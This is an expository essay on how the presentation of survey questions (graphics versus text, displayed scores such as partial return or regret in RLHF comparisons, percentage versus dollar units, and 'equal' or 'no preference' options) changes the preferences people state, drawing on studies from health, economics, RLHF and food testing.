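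Müller also concludes that format matters most when adapting has a medium cost. The evidence for this is weaker than for the broader finding that people respond less to costs shown on graphs, which was significant in both experiments. The relevant statistical interaction was only just significant in the first experiment (p = 0.049) and not significant in the second (p = 0.096).

Several participants said afterwards that they had noticed their choices changing with the format, although they knew the situation was the same. People who notice this may try to be consistent, so an experiment that shows everyone both formats can underestimate the effect on people who see only one.

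### Words and pictures in health surveys

Health researchers often use discrete choice experiments, which ask people to choose between options whose attributes vary systematically from question to question. In *The influence of choice task layout on the outcomes*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues compared words with graphics in a survey about vaccinating babies against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. They sent the survey to the parents of 2,500 newborns. It contained the same nine questions twice, once in words and once in graphics, and each option had five attributes.

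*Words or graphics to present a Discrete Choice Experiment* (2015) reports a survey completed by parents of 959 babies. The parents preferred words to graphics, and words also produced more valid estimates of how much each attribute mattered. Graphics did not help people understand the attributes. The difference in validity implies that the estimates themselves differed, so the format affected the measured preferences as well as how much parents liked the survey.

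Other researchers have chosen graphs because they expected them to help. In *Value judgment of new medical treatments*, Nicolet, van Asselt and colleagues (2020) asked 1,253 members of the Dutch public and 1,389 patients which of two people should receive a new treatment. They drew each person's life on a graph, with age along the bottom and quality of life up the side, and shaded the area that represented the benefit of treatment. They also included written notes to explain the graph.

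This design may favour treatments that add many years of life. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the number of years by the quality of life during them. The shaded area on this graph shows that product. A treatment that adds 20 years produces a much bigger area than one that adds 2, and it catches the eye before the patient's age or the cause of the illness does. Extra years of life were among the attributes that mattered most to respondents. They may care just as much about extra years when they read a written description, but Nicolet and colleagues had no text-only group, so they can't tell whether the graph influenced this preference.

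*Stated job preferences of three health worker cadres in Ethiopia* described jobs in text instead of pictures, because pictures can suggest meanings that the words do not. Little evidence supports either choice. *Visualizing risk*, a study of graphics in choice experiments about health, notes that researchers know little about which types of graphic best help people understand risks.

Graphs of risk can also exaggerate or hide a difference, depending on whether they include the people who were unharmed. Suppose one product injures 6 people in 1,000 and a safer one injures 3. A picture of only the injured makes the difference look big, because it shows six figures next to three. An icon array shows everyone as a grid of symbols, with the injured coloured in. In grids of 1,000 symbols, the injured are hard to find, and the products look almost equally safe.

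Stone and colleagues (1997) found that people would pay more for a safer product when they saw the number of people harmed as a picture instead of a numeral. In later work (2003), they attributed this to the pictures drawing attention to the people harmed and away from the total number at risk. If that is right, the effect depends on the picture leaving out the people who were not harmed, and an icon array of the whole group should weaken it.

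### Liking, understanding and choosing

Liking a chart or finding it clear does not mean that people understand it better, although researchers sometimes defend charts on those grounds. A format can also change what people understand without changing what they choose.

*The Lure of Beauty* (Gaissmaier, Tiede and Garcia-Retamero, 2023) reports an experiment in which 160 Spanish students received information about the benefits and side effects of three painkillers. Half the students could choose between graphs and numbers, and 62.5% of them chose graphs. The other half were randomly assigned one of the two formats. Students rated the graphs as more attractive (3.77 out of 5) than the numbers (3.20). But they answered a smaller share of questions correctly with graphs (69.2%) than with numbers (73.9%), across one test with the information in front of them and another from memory two hours later.

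Letting students choose their format didn't noticeably improve their overall knowledge. Those who picked graphs did no better on a separate test of graph reading than those who picked numbers. They found the graphs more accessible than students assigned graphs at random did, but they knew no more about the painkillers.

The average also combines students with different levels of skill at reading graphs. Poor graph readers scored 66.7% with graphs and 76.2% with numbers. Good graph readers scored 77.4% with graphs and 70.3% with numbers, although this difference was not statistically reliable. A survey that uses only charts could therefore leave some people understanding the options less well, even if most people like the charts. Gaissmaier and colleagues suspect that the problem would be bigger outside a university, where fewer people read graphs well.

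*Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* (Abukmail, Bakhit and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 randomised trials with 9,737 participants and found no format that people consistently understood best. In one trial about middle ear infections, people who saw a table answered 85% of questions correctly, compared with 72% of those who read ordinary text, but the format didn't affect whether they would recommend antibiotics to a family member.

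In the other trial, 451 people read about colon cancer. Those who saw a curve of how many patients were still alive understood more than those who saw a curve of how many had died, and they were more likely to choose preventive surgery over annual check-ups. Both curves give the same information. The different choices might be due to better understanding or to the focus on survival, and the trial's results can't separate the two.

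The investment game shows why a shift towards a particular answer doesn't prove that people understood more. Participants who scored higher on Gaba and colleagues' short test of quantitative reasoning chose the fair model less often. If text had worked simply by improving people's arithmetic, it might have pushed some of them towards the higher average return instead.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In the study of models that predict reoffending, the two groups with a display did much better on questions about trade-offs than the group without one, but they didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher.

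Studies of presentation formats measure what people choose less often than whether they understand or like the format. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* (van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 28 studies. Of the 17 about survival or the course of the disease, 11 measured understanding or mental effort, 10 measured whether people liked the format or found it useful, and 7 measured which treatment they chose. Only one of the seven studies about side effects measured treatment choice, and none of the five about quality of life did.

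Survey designers can pilot a questionnaire without testing whether its format changes people's choices. Nicolet and colleagues asked eight people whether their graphs were attractive and easy to understand, and whether they could make a choice. The answers were encouraging, but they couldn't show whether the same people would have chosen differently after reading the same information in words.

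## Showing or withholding exact figures

The agency's survey could say, without giving numbers, that tool 1 is slightly more accurate and tool 2 has a much smaller gap between groups. Respondents would have to guess what "slightly" and "much" mean, and their answers would reflect those guesses as well as their values.

Suppose the answers split 50/50, and the analyst again reports that one point of accuracy is worth two points of gap. If respondents took "slightly" to mean 2 points and guessed the gap correctly, they were balancing 2 points against 8, so one point of accuracy is worth four points of gap to them. In general, if people imagine a difference of $x$ in accuracy and $y$ in the gap, an even split shows only that $ax = gy$, so $a/g = y/x$. The analyst can't recover this ratio without knowing what people imagined.

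Exact figures remove the guesswork, but people may pick the option with the better number without asking whether it measures something they care about. This risk depends on what the number describes. Respondents who are told that tool 1 is 90% accurate still have to weigh that accuracy against the 10-point gap. An "overall score" of 81 for tool 1 and 84 for tool 2 would already include trade-off weights chosen by whoever wrote the formula. If respondents followed the score, the researcher would be measuring those weights.

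### A score on the screen

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to produce this kind of conformity on purpose. An RLHF algorithm assumes some preference model, and it learns the wrong values if people don't choose as it assumes. Other researchers have looked for more realistic models, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer to fit the assumed model.

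Their participants learned a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point on an ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. After playing, participants compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

Two quantities can describe how good a path is. Its partial return is the number of points the van collects along it. Its regret is the number of points the van gives up compared with the best possible play. It equals the best final score available at the start minus the best final score still available after the path.

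In an invented example, the van is six moves from the destination on ordinary road, so its best possible final score is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A goes three moves towards the destination. Path B goes three moves the other way, with a coin on the last move, and leaves the van nine moves from the destination.

| | Partial return | Best final score still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 | 44 | 0 |
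| Path B | −2 | −2 + 50 − 9 = 39 | 5 |

Path B has the better partial return, but path A has the lower regret. Under the logit formula, with these differences unscaled, 73% of people would choose B if they compared partial return, and 99% would choose A if they compared regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also allowed for multiplying the differences by a constant, since they didn't know how random people's answers would be.

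In the main experiment, all participants learned about partial return and regret during the game, under the names "score" and "opportunity cost". Only the display during the comparisons differed. It showed partial return to 39 people, regret to 43 and neither to 42 controls. Everyone answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" for 35 to 50 pairs, and nobody told them to use the numbers.

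The control group chose the path with the higher partial return in 48.6% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. People who saw the partial returns chose it in 75.3%. For regret, agreement was 55.9% in the control group and 75.8% among people who saw the regret values.

Both effects were significant at the 1% level in two kinds of test. One compared how probable the answers were under the logit formula, and the other counted how often people picked the path with the better number. Both tests assume that the answers are independent. If each person counts as a single observation instead, the standard error of each difference is about 10 points. The 27-point rise is still hard to attribute to chance, but the 20-point rise for regret is borderline.

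The groups also judged different pairs, which is a more serious problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected the data in two rounds, and in every pair from the second round one path ended early, for example at the destination. These pairs made up 46% of the comparisons by people who saw partial returns, but 21% of those by the controls. Most people presumably prefer a path that reaches the destination, and the partial-return formula also scores such a path higher because of the 50 points. If the agreement rates combine both rounds, some of the increase could come from the mix of pairs.

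Better understanding of the game is a less likely explanation. If the numbers had only helped people understand the game, both formulas should have fitted best for the group that understood it best. Instead, each formula fitted best for the people who had seen the number corresponding to that formula.

The researchers then used the answers to train a simulated van. They called its driving near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from that of random driving to the best possible score. The van reached this standard more often, at almost every amount of data, when people had seen the number that the learning algorithm assumed they were using.

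### Training people and rewording the question

A developer can display partial return or regret only if the reward function is already known, in which case there is no need to learn it from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tested two methods that don't require knowing the reward function when people make their comparisons. One method trained people to judge by a particular quantity, and the other changed the question they were asked. Within each experiment, all groups judged the same set of pairs, so differences in the mix of pairs could not affect the results.

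| | Formula | Agreement, controls | Agreement, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

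The ten people in each training group practised calculating their quantity and got feedback on whether they had picked the "correct" path. Each person then judged 50 pairs without seeing the numbers.

The trained participants also answered a different question from the controls. The controls were asked "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained on partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far. Answering that required adding up scores, so their answers measure how well they could add and are weak evidence of what they preferred. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they gave an average of 4.2, while people trained on regret gave their own rule 6.3. The partial-return group had therefore followed their rule in three-quarters of comparisons even though their agreement with it was near the middle of the scale.

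Training also made people more willing to choose. The control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 3 of 500 in the partial-return group. The researchers discarded these answers, so this difference does not appear in the final data.

After training on partial return, people's answers fitted the formula much better, yet the van often drove badly. This was partly because adding the same bonus to every move would give both paths in a three-move pair three bonuses and leave the comparison unchanged. The algorithm therefore can't learn from such pairs whether moving loses or earns points, and a van that earns points by moving can keep gaining them by never finishing. Pairs in which one path ends early can settle this, but the data had too few of the right kind. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the van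 drove well more often.

In another experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a new spaceship game with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over, but training on regret had no effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.2. Their lower confidence in calculating the quantity (4.6 against 6.0) seems a better explanation. The control group's answers also already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

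Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no effect on regret.

The last experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, not luck. An alternative formula, the change in expected return, also counts where the van ends up. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would move answers towards this alternative. The question produced no significant shift towards it, but did produce a significant shift towards regret. With the "better decision-making" question, agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, although a drop of this size could easily be chance. Even researchers who study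 these formulas couldn't reliably predict how a new wording would affect answers.

The experiments on training and wording had only nine or ten people per group, so the effect sizes are very uncertain. In the first training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 controls and 9 of 19 people trained on partial return for inattention or poor understanding, but only 1 of 11 trained on regret, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training. The researchers lost the records of how many people they had excluded from the experiment with displayed numbers.

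### Why a game can't reveal people's values

The researchers taught participants what everything in the game was worth, and participants had no prior views about coins or roadblocks. The experiments can therefore show whether people's answers conform to a formula, but not whether displaying a number helps people discover or express their own values.

This limit matters less for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who want people to keep their values and change only how they turn those values into answers. If that works, an algorithm that assumes regret will learn more from people who judge by regret, whatever they care about. But researchers can easily tell these two kinds of change apart only in a game where they know the true values. If a display changed the answers in a survey about fairness, they couldn't look up the respondents' real trade-off weights to see whether those had changed too.

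The invented paths show that a designer can influence people's preferences by choosing which figures to display. Showing the partial returns, −3 and −2, favours path B, while showing the regrets, 0 and 5, favours path A. Both screens are accurate, and neither includes guidance on which number to use. The agency would be making the same kind of choice if it displayed the number of correct decisions for each tool but left respondents to work out how many people in the worse-off group would go without help.

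People might resist a number more when it conflicts with something they care about. The delivery game can't test this, but a small robotics exercise provides limited evidence.

### Volunteers who preferred the lower score

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train robots with fewer human comparisons. Developers start with a rough reward function, and the algorithm uses people's choices to learn a correction to it. In one test, five volunteers watched pairs of clips in which a simulated robot arm tried to open a window. Each training run used 400 comparisons. The total reward the robot earned during each clip, called the cumulative return, appeared above that clip.

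Cao and colleagues illustrate the interface with a pair of clips and report that most volunteers preferred the lower-return clip in comparisons like this one. They explain that a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The reward in this task depended on how close the gripper was to the handle and how far the window had opened. It had no term for smooth movement, which a person watching might well care about.

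This is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. The researchers don't report how often volunteers went against the number, and every volunteer saw it, so we can't tell how they would have answered without it. The result also covers only one kind of comparison. The same volunteers may have rejected the number when one clip looked obviously better and followed it when the clips looked much alike.

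Volunteers chose between two clips. They could call the clips equal, but the researchers asked them to avoid doing so and expected the displayed returns to help when they couldn't decide. A volunteer with no preference might then have picked the clip with the higher return, and the algorithm would have treated that choice as a real preference. Discouraging "equal" answers can therefore give a displayed number more influence when people have little or no preference.

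### Shares of wealth and average amounts

Researchers who use figures must also choose a unit. A dispute about economic inequality shows how much that choice can matter, even when one unit converts directly into the other.

Norton and Ariely (2011), in *Building a Better America*, asked Americans how wealth is distributed in the United States and how it should be. They ran the survey online in 2005, with a sample of 5,522 people according to The Journalist's Resource. In one task, they used three unlabeled pie charts. One showed a perfectly equal distribution, another showed wealth in the United States, and the third showed data from Sweden. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Americans Think About Wealth* describes the Swedish chart as a distribution of wealth, but an editor's note to PBS NewsHour's *Wealth* (2011) explains that it represented income, which is usually spread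 more evenly.

Russell Sage Foundation's *Perceptions of Wealth in America* quotes the researchers' summary that Americans seemed to prefer a country more like Sweden than the United States. Because the charts were unlabelled, people couldn't react to the names of the countries, but they also had to judge the size of the slices by eye and weren't told what a slice would mean for a household.

In another task, respondents stated what percentage of the nation's wealth they thought each fifth of the population, from richest to poorest, owned and ought to own. The Society Pages reports that the richest fifth owned almost 85%. Respondents estimated its share at about 58% on average and thought it should be about 32%.

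Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that asking for percentages had produced such equal answers. Most people never see the total wealth of a fifth of the population, so they have to work it out from what they know about rich and poor households. Eriksson and Simpson instead asked for the average household wealth in each fifth, in dollars.

The two questions should give the same ratio between rich and poor. If each fifth contains $n$ households with average wealth $m$, and the country's total wealth is $W$, then each fifth's share is $nm/W$. Dividing the richest fifth's share by the poorest fifth's cancels $n$ and $W$:

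$$\frac{s_{\text{rich}}}{s_{\text{poor}}} = \frac{m_{\text{rich}}}{m_{\text{poor}}}.$$

Eriksson and Simpson recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person answered both forms of the question about one topic. The researchers also asked about teachers' salaries, which are fairly equal, and visits to web pages, which are extremely unequal. The table gives the ratio between the top and bottom fifths, calculated from the mean percentages and the median dollar amounts or visits.

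| Topic | People | Ratio from percentages | Ratio from averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal household wealth | 249 | 4 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Actual household wealth | 570 | 21 to 1 | 1,500 to 1 |
| Teachers' salaries | 100 | 5.2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| Visits to web pages | 100 | 8.6 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |

The true ratio for wealth was around 1,000 to 1. When people answered in percentages, their ratios were fairly similar for all the topics, but when they answered in averages, their ratios differed between the equal topic and the unequal ones. The difference also appeared within individuals, as 82% of people gave a less unequal answer about ideal wealth in percentages than in dollars.

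Eriksson and Simpson think that people start from an equal split, with 20% for each fifth, and don't move far enough away from it. The result for teachers doesn't quite fit, because in their case the percentages implied more inequality than the averages did. The researchers suggest that people may instead start from a moderately unequal distribution. The scale could also contribute, because anyone who answers in whole percentages and gives every fifth at least 1% can't express a ratio above 96 to 1, even if they believe the true ratio is 1,000 to 1.

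In a further study, 300 Americans answered both forms for actual and ideal wealth. The researchers then explained that typical answers to the two forms contradicted each other. About 58% said they hadn't realised the questions were connected. Another 18% claimed their answers had been consistent, but those answers were just as inconsistent as everyone else's.

Finally, participants chose which of two typical answers was closer to their real view. For actual wealth, 70.2% picked 1,500 to 1 over 20 to 1. For ideal wealth, a narrow majority (56.8%) picked 50 to 1 over 4 to 1, so more than four in ten still chose the much more equal ratio after learning about the contradiction. Participants could not choose a ratio in between.

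The ratio from averages was unstable because, as with willingness to pay, its denominator was small. The 300 participants gave a median of $1.5 million for the richest fifth, the same as in the earlier sample, but $6,000 instead of $1,000 for the poorest, which lowered the ratio from 1,500:1 to 250:1. The percentages again gave ratios of about 20:1 and 4:1, so they were more consistent across samples, though much further from the truth.

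Norton and Ariely (2013), in *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, conceded that asking for averages gave more accurate estimates of actual inequality, though they noted that 1,500:1 was still far from accurate. They defended their conclusion about ideals because people wanted much less inequality than they thought existed in both forms of the question. The ideal ratio was 4:1 against an estimated ratio of about 20:1 when people answered in percentages, and 50:1 against 1,500:1 when they answered in dollars.

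Their reply also raises the possibility that respondents are answering a different question about an ideal society in each form. Percentages make people divide a fixed total, so the poor can get a larger share only if someone else gets a smaller one. With dollar amounts, respondents can make the poor richer without taking anything from the rich. The ratios are still comparable, but someone could sincerely give a different ideal in each form because only one imposes a trade-off.

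Americans say they want less inequality than they perceive whichever unit the question uses, but how much less depends on the unit. A society with a ratio of 4 to 1 would need far more redistribution than one with a ratio of 50 to 1. A policymaker who wants to know how much growth people would give up for more equality needs to know how much less inequality they want, not only that they want less.

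Many people can't recognise their country's income distribution even when they are shown it in a diagram. The World Economic Forum's *How do Americans perceive income inequality?* (2015) describes an international survey in which only 29% of American respondents picked the diagram that matched their country, not much better than chance. Respondents who choose between inequality policies without seeing figures may therefore have very different ideas of the current distribution.

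### Percentages, counts and phrases for the two tools

The agency's survey would supply figures, so its respondents would not have to estimate a distribution from scratch, as people in the inequality surveys did. They would still react to a figure in a particular unit, and accurate descriptions of the same difference can give very different impressions.

The 4-point difference in accuracy also means that tool 2 makes 40% more mistakes, because it is wrong in 14% of cases instead of 10%. That is 400 extra mistakes over 10,000 decisions. Similarly, in a town with 5,000 eligible people in each group, a 10-point gap means that 500 more people go without help in one group than in the other. A count makes it easier to think of the people affected, but its size depends on the population the survey describes. If the agency gave accuracy as a percentage and the gap as a count, it could bias the comparison.

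Müller's reactor experiments hinted that the size of a numeral can itself affect people's choices.

Describing a difference in words avoids large numerals but adds a judgment. A writer who chooses "slightly less accurate" has already decided that 4 points is a small difference, which is part of what the agency wants to ask the public. Including the figure with the phrase stops respondents from imagining a difference of 2 points or 10, but the phrase still influences them. Giving only the figure lets respondents judge the size of the difference themselves.

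## What an "equal" answer means and when people give it

Even when the agency's respondents see exact figures for how far apart the two tools are, some won't want to pick one. An "equal" option gives them a third answer, which the survey records as a tie. People also choose it for reasons other than thinking the tools are equally good.

A respondent may answer "equal" because she is indifferent, meaning she judges the tools equally good and a small improvement to either would decide her choice. Another may suspect that one tool is better, but by too little to notice. Others may find the tools incomparable because they care about both accuracy and fairness and have no ranking of these two combinations. People may also click "equal" when they don't know enough to judge, want to finish the survey quickly, or refuse to trade fairness for accuracy, however much accuracy they would gain. In questions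 about who should get medical treatment, "equal" can also express the moral view that both people deserve the same chance.

The right decision depends on why respondents answer "equal." If they are indifferent, the agency can install whichever tool costs less. If they are undecided, it may do better to wait, explain the tools more fully and ask again. Gerasimou (2021) suggests this for policymakers in general in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. If they refuse the trade-off, no exchange rate between accuracy and the gap represents their preferences.

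The label on the "equal" option affects which of these states lead people to choose it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models were asked to choose between two patients, with a third option that was "Flip a coin" in one case and descriptions such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" in another. A person who can't decide might accept the coin flip without agreeing that both patients deserve the kidney.

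### When a small improvement doesn't break the tie

Orthodox decision theory does not allow for most of these states. It assumes that preferences are complete, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) defines as either preferring one of two outcomes or being exactly indifferent between them. The philosophers Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), challenged this assumption with an argument that also works as a test for surveys.

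Suppose a respondent calls the two tools equal. The agency asks her again, but this time tool 1 is right in 91% of cases instead of 90%, and nothing else has changed. If she was indifferent the first time, the values of the tools were the same, so

$$4a - 8g = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad 5a - 8g = a > 0.$$

If she cares about accuracy at all, she should now choose tool 1. This doesn't depend on the formula, because the improved tool 1 is better than the original and so must also be better than anything exactly as good as the original. If she still answers "equal", her first answer did not mean she was indifferent.

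Chang's example compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Many people would say that neither was more creative than the other. If that meant they were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would have to be more creative than Michelangelo, and this doesn't seem to follow. Raz treats such a result as the mark of options that can't be compared. Chang thinks they can be compared, and that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome has argued that it may be vague which option is better. A survey can't settle this dispute, but on all three views a person who judges options this way has no single exact trade-off weight.

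A failed test rules out indifference but doesn't show which of the other states produced the tie. Larger changes can narrow down the possibilities. The table gives the answers expected from someone who first called the tools equal, if tool 2 stays the same.

| Reason for the first "equal" | Tool 1 is right in 91% of cases | Tool 1 is right in 97% of cases | Tool 1 stays at 90% but has a 2-point gap |
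|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Tool 1 | Tool 1 | Tool 1 |
| Difference too small to notice | Probably "equal" | Tool 1 | Tool 1 |
| Incomparability | Probably "equal" | Tool 1 or "equal" | Tool 1 |
| Not knowing enough | Probably "equal" | Tool 1 or "equal" | Tool 1 |
| Refusing the trade-off | "Equal" | "Equal" | Tool 1 |
| Avoiding effort | "Equal" | "Equal" | Probably "equal" |

In the last column, tool 1 is more accurate and no less fair, so the choice involves no trade-off. Anyone who still clicks "equal" has probably not read the figures. People who find the tools incomparable and people who know too little to compare them give the same pattern of answers. The agency could tell them apart only by giving people more information (for example, about what happens to someone a tool wrongly refuses) and seeing whether they can then choose.

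The same method can measure how wide the undecided range is. Suppose the agency varies tool 1's accuracy one point at a time, and a respondent answers "equal" at every value from 87% to 95%. At 87%, tool 1 would lead by only one point, so a tie would make one point of accuracy worth eight points of gap. A tie at 95% would make it worth about 0.9. Her answers are consistent with every weight in between, but an analyst who had asked only about the original pair would have reported a weight of exactly two.

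Economists have a version of the test that uses only what people choose. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, challenged the common belief that the preferences revealed by a person's choices must be complete. They relaxed a standard consistency rule for choices and showed that an observer may then be able to tell indifference from indecision. In the tool example, the improved tool 1 is added as a third option, and people select every tool they would accept. An indifferent person selects only the improved tool, because she prefers it to both of the others. An undecided person rejects the original tool 1, because the improved one is plainly better, but may keep tool 2, because neither of the other tools is clearly better than it. She would have accepted either original tool if offered only those two, but now she may keep one and reject the other, which an indifferent person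 would have no reason to do.

### Experiments on indifference and indecision

Someone who has to pick one of two options will do so even if she has no ranking of them, so an ordinary choice can't show that a ranking is missing. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) therefore let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between lotteries. Someone who is indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so she shouldn't pay. People did pay, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are significantly incomplete. But some people might pay to keep their options open even when they have a ranking, perhaps because they expect their tastes to change.

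Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, in effect ran a small-improvement test with money. Students at Maastricht University chose between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. Urn B had an unknown mix of colours. Urn A had a known mix that changed across the 21 rows of a table, from 100 red balls to none in steps of five. In every row, students could also click "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then pick an urn for them.

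A student who thinks urn B has, say, 40 red balls should be indifferent in at most one row. But a student who thinks the number could be anywhere from 33 to 47 may be unable to rank the urns when urn A has 35, 40 or 45. Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 23% never clicked "indifferent", 29% clicked it once and 48% clicked it at least twice. The researchers excluded another 20 for choosing an obviously worse option in the first or last row, but report similar results with everyone included.

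Cettolin and Riedl tested whether people clicked "indifferent" repeatedly because a five-point change in the odds was too small to notice. They replaced urn B with a certain €7.50 for a new group. If the change was too small to notice, this group should also have clicked "indifferent" repeatedly, but 90% of the 40 students analysed did so once or never. This is good evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the certain payment was exactly half the prize, which gave students an obvious row in which to switch.

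A third experiment raised urn B's prize to €20, which should have moved ties to rows where urn A had better odds. Ties did move that way, but the increase was significant in only two rows (p = 0.04 and p = 0.05). About 60% of this group clicked "indifferent" at least twice.

These results show that people use a button labelled "indifferent" when they are not indifferent, but it is less clear what they mean by it. A student may not know how to rank the urns, or may prefer to let chance decide. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate these explanations. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) traces deliberate randomising to three sources: indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. The students had difficulty because they lacked information about urn B, which is a different problem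 from knowing everything about the two tools and still being unable to weigh fairness against accuracy.

Gerasimou's experiment involved no uncertainty. He showed 273 people 50 different menus drawn from a set of £10 gift cards and let them choose as many options as they liked from each. One group had to choose at least one, while the other could avoid choosing for a small cost. He then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's choices under three models, one with complete preferences and two with incomplete ones.

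At least one model came within 10% of a perfect fit for 56% of the participants. Models with complete preferences fitted best for 34% of participants, and models with incomplete preferences for 22%. Nearly 80% of the people whom the models explained well were indifferent between at least two options, so an "equal" answer often does mean that someone values the options equally. But about two-thirds of those with incomplete preferences were indifferent between some options and undecided between others, and a single "equal" button would have mixed the two. None of the models fitted the other 44% of participants well. Gift cards are also familiar goods, and indecision may be more common when people weigh something they have never had to put a price on.

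### Preferences between identical foods

People who have no preference may also pick one of the options instead of pressing the "equal" button. Food companies often ask consumers to taste two products and say which they prefer, with "no preference" as a third answer. An identical-pair test checks how well people use that answer by giving them two samples of the same product, which food researchers call a "placebo" pair.

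Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that a majority of consumers stated a preference between identical samples of potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Xia, Rivera‐Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, report that keeping only the people who answer "no preference" to the identical pair often leaves just 20–35% of the original sample. The other 65–80% stated a preference they had no obvious reason to have.

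People are similarly reluctant to answer "no preference" when the options differ only slightly. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues gave 90 consumers two kinds of chips, classic and lightly salted, and two fruit drinks, with 7% and 8% sugar. In each of three test procedures, fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference". Overall, the consumers preferred the sweeter drink and the saltier chips, but individuals often changed their preference between procedures.

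The usual explanation is that the test itself suggests an answer. Someone who is given two cups and asked which is better will reasonably assume that the cups differ, and may feel that answering "no preference" means failing the task. Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Xia and colleagues used unusual instructions and questions to reverse these hints, and could then keep 80–90% of their sample. The taste of the product can't explain such a large change, so most of the false preferences must come from how researchers set up and word the test.

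The share of people who state a preference between identical samples also depends on the product. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a proposal to establish this share, called an "identicality norm", for each product category. One likely reason it varies is that samples of some foods are more alike than samples of others. Two cups from one carton of juice are nearly the same, but two chips from one bag can differ in salt and thickness, so a preference between them may be genuine. Tasting the first sample can also change how the second one tastes, especially if the flavour is strong. Norms also differ between countries, with Japanese consumers closer to Koreans than to Americans.

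The wording of the question also affects how often people state false preferences. In *Paired Preference Tests*, a study of chips, milk and orange juice, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011) found that some questions about buying produced fewer false preferences than questions about liking. Perhaps people who imagine that one sample tastes slightly better don't think the difference would affect what they buy. Kim and colleagues found slightly fewer false preferences when people rated each sample on a scale instead of naming a favourite. A six-point scale did best, but only because two ratings are more likely to match when the scale has fewer points.

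### What the identical pair corrects

A company that knows how people answer when samples are identical can compare its real result with that baseline. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) recommend using those baseline answers as the expected frequencies in a chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones.

In an invented example, 200 people taste an old and a new recipe, and another 200 taste two samples of the old one.

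| | First sample | No preference | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe and new recipe | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Old recipe twice | 80 | 40 | 80 |

An analyst who assumes that people without a preference would split evenly among the three answers expects about 67 of each. Under that assumption, even the identical samples give a highly significant result (a chi-squared value of 16, p = 0.0003), and the company would conclude that people have a preference between two identical products. With the identical pair as the baseline, the chi-squared value for the two recipes is 8.75 (p = 0.013).

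That second p-value is still too small, because the baseline comes from only 200 people and would vary in another sample. Christensen and colleagues show that treating an estimated norm as exact produces too many false positives unless the sample behind it is very large. A chi-squared test that treats both rows as samples gives p = 0.12, so the evidence that people prefer the old recipe is weak.

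The baseline can also reveal preferences when the answers are evenly split. Suppose each recipe had received 95 answers, with only 10 for "no preference". Since 40 people had no preference between identical samples, the drop to 10 suggests that many consumers do care and that they are divided about which recipe is better. Without the baseline, the company might take the even split to mean that people didn't care.

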